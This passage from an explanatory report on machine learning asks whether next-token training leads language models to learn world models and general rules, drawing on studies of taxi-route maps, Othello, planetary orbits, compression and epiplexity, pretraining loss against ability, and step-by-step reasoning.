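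Detours had a larger practical effect. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. A model that had learned an accurate street map could have planned a new route after each detour.

### A good map, unreliably used

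*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* infers the models' maps from their outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks.

Researchers found a direction in this model for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the direction to identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses these directions, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the one for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. Using directions for random intersections instead succeeded in 8% of tests.

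The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circle of directions representing the bearing to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so it needs more than a map to navigate.

The researchers trace most of the illegal turns to superposition. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so these directions interfere with each other. In the researchers' test, the start and the destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. After many moves, if the end of the route is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and a wrong intersection can become the most active. Many of these errors are harmless, because the model gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns.

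When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position after every move, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but it is a poor measure of whether the model represents two routes as reaching the same place. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model represented the shared intersection correctly. The failures came from the long and unusual routes that the test creates.

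The reply rescues only one of the three models, as these results show:

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The first two numerical columns come from Vafa and colleagues and the last from Beckmann and colleagues. The model that was best at finding shortest routes had one of the poorest maps. Random walks reach the same intersection from many directions and leave it for many destinations, whereas shortest routes use only a few sensible approaches. A model can predict shortest routes well without learning what would happen elsewhere.

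Vafa and colleagues found that the training games had a similar effect in Othello. A version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as they forced it to make unexpected moves. The version trained on random games did well on both tests. The championship set was far smaller, with about 140,000 games, so its lack of variety may not be the only cause of the failures.

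The random-walk model gives mixed evidence for link 5. It learned a map of the streets from next-token training alone, and that map stayed intact on routes unlike those in training. But the model's procedure for finding its position on the map became less reliable on those routes, so a model can contain the right rule and still fail to apply it.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century. Newton later explained these orbits by a force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also covers falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

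A model with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but its predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger version of the test, the researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times when applied to predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

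Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, since a search applied to inaccurate predictions can return a different formula each time even if the errors have a single cause. The result still shows that learning to predict orbits very accurately did little to help the model learn about force.

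### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner must favour some ways of extending them over others, a preference called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test whether a trained model tends to learn rules based on the true state of the world. Unlike the probes described so far, which examine the contents of a model's vectors, it measures what the model learns from new examples.

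Consider a counter that starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves right, moves left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave it on square 2. The test has four steps:

1. Give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the model further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the square it ends on.
3. Record the labels that the model predicts for other sequences.
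4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

If the model relies on squares, it should always give the same label to two sequences that end on the same square, and across the repetitions it should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score each property separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a model that labels every sequence 0 would score 1 on the first property.

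With five squares, the transformer's next-token predictions were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one never trained on it scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves gave the model no bias towards rules based on the board.

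Many of the errors arose because the models tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, its drawings were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. This makes sense for a model that had only needed to predict the next move. This tendency does not rule out a detailed map, though, because the random-walk taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns, yet can tell nearly all of them apart.

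The Othello version of the test is also unusually demanding. Two boards that differ in one disc get unrelated random labels, but a model that represents the squares separately would tend to give them similar labels, which lowers its score. Results were better on more ordinary tasks. When the researchers trained transformers to identify which player had more discs, the one already trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one starting from scratch. Next-token training had therefore taught the model something that helped with the new task, even if it was not a clean preference for rules about boards.

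Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with ten known force values and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. This result is weak evidence about what language models can do now, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

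### Kepler's rule or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the orbit study, argues that the model's setup kept it from learning the law. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, so the model has to learn the order of the bins. A linear probe on the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model needs accurate positions to calculate distances and, from them, forces.

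Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the earlier positions during training to teach the model to correct them. They also varied how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
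|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the model can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse well when the data are noisy, but they give the planet's location and velocity, which are all that Newton's method needs. The model with the long history made better predictions, so lowering the prediction error favoured Kepler's rule.

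Both rules are correct for these orbits. They give different predictions if, for example, a spacecraft briefly fires its engine. An ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the burn would be wrong, but Newton's method could continue from the latest two positions. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to generalise further for this kind of reason, but they did not test this. Their evidence also comes only from probes, so it is unknown whether the network uses the forces to make its predictions.

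A model can therefore predict well by learning a real rule that is too narrow for the next problem. The replies to the taxi and orbit studies weaken the claim that transformers cannot learn underlying rules. They also suggest that success depends on choices that next-token training does not determine, such as how varied the data is, how it is divided into tokens and how long the context is.

Systems that act can have similar gaps that their success at a task doesn't reveal. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn both to control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart, and to predict how the objects move. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. One agent was trained on 30 tasks, and its reward on a task had no significant correlation with the accuracy of its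 internal predictions.

### Identical outputs from different networks

The two kinds of model in the orbit experiments made slightly different predictions, but two networks can give exactly the same outputs and still be organised very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns that point's colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

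Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. For each image, the researchers trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce it. They then changed individual parameters in both networks. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, one parameter opened and closed the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a parameter usually distorted the picture without producing a meaningful change of this kind.

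Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if separate parts of the network do work that a single part could do, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face independently. It is entangled if things that should vary separately, such as the mouth and the eyes, change together. They hypothesise that ordinary training produces this organisation in large models too, and that it harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

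The skull networks show that a network can produce the correct output without a tidy mechanism. The grid-walking networks showed this too, reaching the same ideal loss with and without a separate map. The skull networks are much weaker evidence about language models, because each learned only one image, and nothing in a single picture of a skull indicates that its mouth can move. Visitors to Picbreeder instead chose among many variations, which could favour a network whose parts changed independently.

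Gradient descent can produce factored representations, which keep different processes separate. In experiments by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, transformers kept five processes separate early in training, even when this made predictions worse. The training data contained the processes in many combinations, which provided evidence that they could vary separately. Human writing probably provides such evidence for only some concepts, so a large language model may well be factored in some areas and fractured in others. Nobody has measured how much of a large language model is organised in each way.

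### Whether models converge on one representation

A more optimistic view is that better models come to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argue that images and text record the same events in different ways, so models trained on either should converge on a shared statistical picture of those events.

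Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that match, so two matches out of ten give 0.2. Better language models scored higher, but the highest average was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

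*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between models' representations comes from how researchers measure similarity. Wider networks can score higher on common measures even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score found by chance. The paper corrected for both effects by comparing the real scores with scores calculated after shuffling which items were paired.

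After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. The models' representations still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Different models may therefore place the same items near each other without sharing an exact geometry.

Even if all models converged on the same representations, this would not explain their reasoning. Simon and colleagues list common representations across models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. Models trained on similar data could converge because they learned the same rules or because they learned the same shortcuts. Networks can also represent concepts in the same way but compute with them differently. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition both represent numbers as points on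 a circle, but they use those points differently to compute the sum.

### Uneven reliability in current models

The strongest models now solve famous open problems but still make mistakes on easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already answered wrongly. On a single attempt, the best five models scored between 96% and 98%. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, on repeated attempts and on slightly altered versions.

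The drop could mean that the models lack the rule, since a person who understands a simple question can usually answer a slight variation of it. It could also mean that the models have the rule but sometimes fail to use it. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get five attempts in a row right only about 86% of the time. As with the taxi model, researchers would have to examine the models' internal workings to tell which explanation is correct.

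Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceived images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text questions. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture will get the wrong total however well it can add. The exam is good evidence that current models are unreliable on some easy tasks, but only a minority of the errors could come from a missing rule of reasoning.

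## Compression and the preference for simple solutions

A model with only partial rules for addition can fit most of the same sums as one that has learned to carry, so a good fit does not explain why training would find the real rule. The main general non-geometric explanation is that the real rule is a shorter description of the data. On this account, training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text, and good compression favours the process that produced the text over a list of cases.

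### Prediction as compression

Recording a token takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because 3 bits can pick out one of eight equally likely possibilities. In the toy model from the start of the report, "Paris" had a probability of 0.727 and takes 0.46 bits, while "banana" takes 7.6. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values calculated with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

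A file can't contain 0.46 of a bit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as one number. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that piece in the same way for the next token. After three tokens with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the interval has a length of 1/64, and about 6 bits are enough to specify a point inside it. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) puts the overhead for long texts at a couple of bits in total.

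A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Lowering the loss by 0.1 bits per token shortens the code for a trillion tokens by 12.5 gigabytes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

### The shortest description of a text

Suppose a text contains a million sums of four-digit numbers. Someone who cannot add needs about 14 bits to record each answer, or 14 million bits in total. A program for addition might take 1,000 bits and can then produce every answer, so using it gives a shorter description once the text has more than about 70 sums. No such program exists for a million random telephone numbers, so their shortest description is the list itself.

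The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant, which is the same for every text.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the text so far and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The total weight is

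M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability that token a comes next is proportional to M(xa).

If a computable process generates the text and can be described in K bits, the mixture M includes that process with a weight of about 2^(−K). M therefore gives any text at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives it, so encoding the text with M's predictions takes at most about K more bits than with the true process's, however long the text is. If the process takes a million bits to describe, the excess over a trillion tokens averages at most about a millionth of a bit per token.

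Ilya Sutskever applied this reasoning to neural networks in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. A compressor that handles two datasets together can describe whatever they share once instead of twice. Textbook sums and shop invoices both involve addition, so their shortest joint description contains a single adding program for both. The compression account therefore connects link 1 of the geometry argument to link 5 without relying on directions or distances. Sutskever has also used the example of a detective novel, where a reader has to work out who did it to predict the name that follows "the murderer is".

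### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction or compute K(x), because a short program that is still running might eventually print the text, and no general method can determine whether it will. The guarantee also doesn't account for running time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short secret number into a long sequence, which cryptographers design so that no fast method can distinguish it from coin flips. The shortest description of the sequence is the generator and its secret number, but no practical predictor would find it.

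A trained network is also not a short program in any obvious sense. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, so using the model to compress one gigabyte of text would require storing sixteen times as much data as the original. Delétang and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, formats designed for those purposes. But this comparison leaves out the size of the model.

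A good reply to the objection about size is that the parameters never need to be sent. A sender and a receiver can start with the same untrained network and train it in the same way as the text arrives, encoding each token before the network learns from it. The sender transmits only the training program and the encoded tokens. The length of the encoded tokens is the sum of the losses during training, so a huge network can give a short description if it learns quickly. This defends the claim that pretraining compresses, but it does not show that the finished network contains anything like the shortest program.

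A short description also does not have to consist mainly of rules. Suppose a model that has never seen a particular software licence would need 10,000 bits to encode it. If the licence appears in 100,000 files, storing it saves almost a billion bits. In the earlier example of long carries, a model that could not carry had a loss of 5 nats, or about 7.2 bits, on one token in a million. Learning to carry would save only about 7 million bits over a trillion tokens. Both kinds of knowledge help compression in proportion to the bits they save, so storing the licence helps more than a hundred times as much as learning to carry.

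The shortest description of the text therefore includes a process behind it only if including that process saves more bits than it takes to specify. Addition meets this condition because it takes a short program and occurs throughout the text. When a rule would take a long program and applies to only a handful of passages, a compressor uses fewer bits by storing those passages directly.

### What gradient descent counts as simple

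The loss does not penalise complexity, and networks can memorise even random labels. If training still tends to find rules, something must steer it towards simple functions among the many that fit the data. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias and have proved or observed it for several kinds of model, though "simple" means something different in each.

A simple example is a model with two parameters that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Infinitely many settings of the parameters fit this example. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so it ends at w = (1, 2). Of all the settings that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares, 5. The setting (0, 2.5) is simpler in that it ignores the first input and uses only one parameter, but its sum of squares is 6.25 and gradient descent does not reach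 it.

| Model | Kind of evidence | What "simple" means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Proof | Small parameters, or the widest margin between two classes |
| Extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move | Proof | Patterns that vary slowly across the inputs, which the network learns first |
| Small networks on yes-or-no inputs | Experiments | A table of answers that compresses well |
| Small transformers on yes-or-no inputs | Experiments | Answers that seldom change when one input changes |

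The experiments on small networks come closest to Solomonoff's idea. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) set the parameters of a small network at random and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so choosing among them uniformly at random would practically never produce the same one twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and their tables of answers compress well. This bias exists before any training. Later work on small tasks found that, among the functions that fit the data, gradient training tends to reach much the same ones as random sampling would.

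Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of transformers and recurrent networks, which is how often changing one input changes the answer. Both randomly initialised and trained transformers tended to compute functions with low sensitivity, more so than recurrent networks.

A function can have a short program and still be highly sensitive to its inputs. The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A program for it takes a few lines, yet changing any single input changes the answer, so it is as sensitive as a function can be. Parity is notoriously hard for transformers to learn from examples alone. Long carries can also make addition sensitive. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so changing one input digit changes every digit of the answer. Full addition has a short program, but a rule that estimates the leading digit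 and ignores distant carries is less sensitive. A preference for low sensitivity could therefore steer a network away from the rule that Solomonoff induction would favour.

Nobody has shown which of these preferences, if any, governs the training of a large language model. The best hint from next-token training is the experiment with five hidden processes, in which small transformers trained on artificial text first learned a low-dimensional factored representation, even when noise made it less accurate. This is a preference for a simple representation over a better fit.

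### Structure that a limited observer can extract

The output of a short program has barely more Kolmogorov complexity than its input, because the output can be described as "run this program on this input". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, so by this measure the trained network contains very little information, even though it is large and plays better than any human.

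Finzi and colleagues resolve this by limiting the observer's computing power. Let X be the data and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program. What remains, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

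Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a trivial one. The word "yes" repeated a million times has little of either. A pseudorandom sequence looks like coin flips to an observer with little computing power, but one with unlimited computing power could find the generator. Computer code and prose have a lot of both, because they contain patterns worth describing and details that nobody could predict.

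A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to take the area under the loss curve above the final loss. Suppose a network averages 6 bits per token on its first million tokens, 4 on the second million and 3 from then on. The area is 3 million plus 1 million bits, or 4 million, which is the extra loss accumulated while the network was still learning. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the area is zero. The estimate depends on the network as well as the data, because a network that learns more slowly has a larger area even if it ends up learning the same things. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between a teacher network's predictions and a student's as the student learns.

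The definition matters for link 1. Under it, Finzi and colleagues identify two cases in which a model that perfectly matches the distribution of its training text can contain something that the process behind the text lacks.

One is induction, where the predictor has to work backwards to something the generator started with. The two coins and the prime factors described earlier are both examples, because flipping a coin is easier than inferring which coin it is, and multiplying primes is easier than factoring their product.

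The other case is emergence. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a rule about their eight neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, keep their shape and move one cell diagonally every four steps. An observer with unlimited computing power can apply the rule to every cell and does not need the concept of a glider. An observer with limited computing power who must predict the grid 400 steps ahead does much better by recognising the glider and moving it 100 cells diagonally. The best predictor this observer can run therefore uses a concept that is not in the rule that generates the data.

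Both cases support the compression account because they show how predicting text can require methods that nobody used to produce it. They also explain why limits on computing power might encourage reasoning with higher-level concepts. Gradient descent may still fail to find these methods, as it did on the hard path-finding puzzle described earlier.

Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. In their measurements, text contains much more learnable structure than images do. Much of the information in an image is in the exact pixel values, which are mostly unpredictable, so a network learns little from them. A network that has learned more structure has more parts it can reuse on other tasks, such as circuits for copying a pattern from earlier in the text.

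Epiplexity measures how much structure a network can extract from data, regardless of its relevance. A network could extract millions of bits of structure from chess games, with hardly any of it useful for law. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular unfamiliar task, and their evidence on transfer is correlational.

They also found that presenting the same data in a different order can raise the training loss yet improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. Classical information theory cannot explain this, because the total information in a text does not depend on the order of reading. But a harder order can force a network to learn more. Lower loss therefore does not always indicate more transferable knowledge, even among networks trained on the same data.

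### How closely loss tracks ability

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki called the measure perplexity and proposed it as a shared gauge of progress. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.) Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the measure tracks prediction, not success at tasks, although it has matched impressions of real-world performance well.

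In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures, which cover 13 models, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Leaving out an internal OpenAI model, they found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning and mathematics. But many other things improved over the same months, so the timing does not show that better prediction caused the advances. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the faster fall in loss to two years of delayed research reaching OpenAI's models all at once.

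The earlier years fit the compression account less well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Part of this could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text as well as before has an 11% higher loss per token.

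Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with comparisons that mostly avoid this problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. These are some of the figures, as tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with ability measured by Anthropic's own index:

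| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason by reinforcement learning, and Lorica credits this training with much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these four models but scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not have that training, and the one with the lower loss scores higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the correct token. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%, a small improvement in prediction, and it scores ten points higher. As with o1 and o3, the scores of Anthropic's models don't line up with their losses. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

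Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the two effects together for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text written after the models' training data ended. A formula with two inputs, the base model's loss and the finished model's release date, predicted scores on a broad index of abilities with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The choice of text made little difference, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's results reflect its models' growing specialisation in code. The release date captures everything that changed over time apart from the loss, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

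All of these are finished models, so they provide little evidence about whether two base models with the same loss can reason equally well. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared base models of different sizes trained on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on the tests, including mathematics problems, whatever their size. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold.

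*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same loss can differ in ability. The models learned to fill in missing words, mostly in simplified artificial languages. Among those that had reached the lowest possible loss, larger models and models trained for longer did better on new tasks. The better models were also in flatter regions of parameter space, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Loss is still a good guide to ability when developers follow one training recipe, but the recipe affects which of the many low-loss models training produces.

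### The state of the general theory

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework explains why deep learning works. Classical learning theory gave guarantees for simple models with few parameters, but neural networks generalise better than those guarantees imply. Simon and colleagues expect a new theory to resemble mechanics in physics, predicting averages accurately instead of guaranteeing the worst case. They base this on five bodies of work: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws such as the smooth fall of loss with scale, methods for separating the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across different systems.

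The German magazine Spektrum reported that physicists had explained the success of language models such as ChatGPT. The report seems to be based on a theory of the first kind, and its source is probably *Scaling and Renormalization in High-Dimensional Regression*, by Alexander Atanasov and colleagues in Cengiz Pehlevan's group at Harvard. The group's *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026) links the paper to news coverage from the same period, and Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* describes a matching model.

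The paper studies ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features while adding a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data, the method learns a fraction η/(η + λ) of the true weight along a direction in which the inputs have variance η. Limited data adds random error, and the paper shows that on average this error acts like a larger penalty κ in place of λ. Physicists call such a replacement renormalisation. For n training examples, κ satisfies

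κ (1 − (1/n) Σ η/(η + κ)) = λ, summed over all directions.

Suppose there is no penalty (λ = 0) and there are twice as many features as examples, all with variance 1. The sum is then 2n/(1 + κ), which must equal n, so κ = 1. The model behaves as if it had been trained with a penalty. If the variances differ and κ is still 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its true weight and one with variance 1/9 keeps only 10%. A model with more parameters than data therefore need not overfit badly, because it learns the strong patterns and mostly suppresses the weak ones. As the data grows, κ falls and the model learns weaker patterns, which gives smooth curves of error against data like those of large networks.

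The analysis of ridge regression explains how models with more parameters than examples can succeed. But the features in ridge regression are fixed in advance, whereas a language model has to learn its own, and a weighted sum of features cannot carry out several steps of inference. The analysis explains generalisation to new examples of a familiar kind, but not recombination or far transfer.

The open questions listed by Simon and colleagues include three that bear on the compression account: how to describe the structure of natural data, which kind of complexity training minimises, and what exactly a feature is. Without a description of natural text, nobody can calculate how many bits a given rule would save. And until researchers know which complexity training minimises, they cannot use the claim that it prefers simple solutions to predict whether a network will learn addition or a less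 sensitive shortcut.

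## How text with worked steps teaches step-by-step reasoning

A model can write down an intermediate result and then read it back. The geometric and compression accounts leave this ability out, because they mostly concern what happens inside a network before it produces the next token. Some researchers think the ability explains much of why next-token training generalises to reasoning. They argue that the training text teaches a model to take single steps, and that the model solves new problems by writing those steps one after another.

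### Linking things that never appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that writing out steps can improve a model's answer, even though it adds no new information about the world, because each training document covers only a small set of related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but hardly any page gives the climate of "France's capital". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

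Suppose that weather reports mention overnight rain and whether a river flooded, while traffic reports mention the river and whether a bridge closed. No document mentions both the rain and the bridge. The river floods after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones. The bridge closes on 80% of days with a flood and 10% of days without one. If the rain affects the bridge only through the river, then

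P(closed | rain) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(closed | dry) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

If half of all nights are rainy, the bridge closes on 48.5% of days. A model trained on text that never mentions rain and the bridge together may fall back on this overall figure when someone asks about the bridge after a rainy night. If it first writes down the state of the river, it writes "flooded" nine times in ten and then gives closure a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it gives 0.1. Neither estimate is correct, but their average over many chains is 0.73, the correct probability after a rainy night.

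Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error when each variable in a line influences the next and the training text shows only neighbouring pairs. Their proof assumes that training also pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities, and that the true probabilities meet a symmetry condition. When two variables never appear together, only this pull affects the prediction, so the direct estimate is a uniform guess. If each learned link is 90% truth and 10% uniform guess, two links in a row are 81% truth, which leaves 19% of the direct estimate's error. Over ten links the share of truth falls to 35%, so intermediate steps help less as the chain grows.

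To test the idea, the researchers generated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with random influences between them, and chose ten networks in which some distant variables were strongly related. For each network, they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood, and 25 related pairs never appeared together. They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and had it predict the value of the other. The model either answered immediately or first generated other variables, which the researchers did not specify, until it reached the target.

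With local samples, the self-chosen steps brought the estimates much closer to the true probabilities, and worked about as well as ideal steps supplied by the researchers. The control conditions narrow down the reason:

- Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the benefit does not come from extra computation alone.
- When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. The model then had no reliable steps to combine and tended to give each variable's overall frequency.
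- When each sample contained nearly all the variables, writing steps made little difference.

The locally trained model also needed less data when it chose its own steps. It took about 200 million tokens to reach an accuracy that direct prediction reached after about 650 million, even though the model predicting directly had seen complete samples with no pairs withheld. These figures come from averaging ten chains of steps. With only one or two chains, noise made the step-by-step answers worse than direct ones.

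This is a clear case of recombination, and it came from next-token training alone. But the format was unusually helpful. Every training sample looked like a chain of steps and named its last variable at the top as the "target", so the model was trained to work towards a stated goal. There were also only 100 variables, few enough for a model to generate one after another until it happened to reach the target.

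### Tracing answers back to documents

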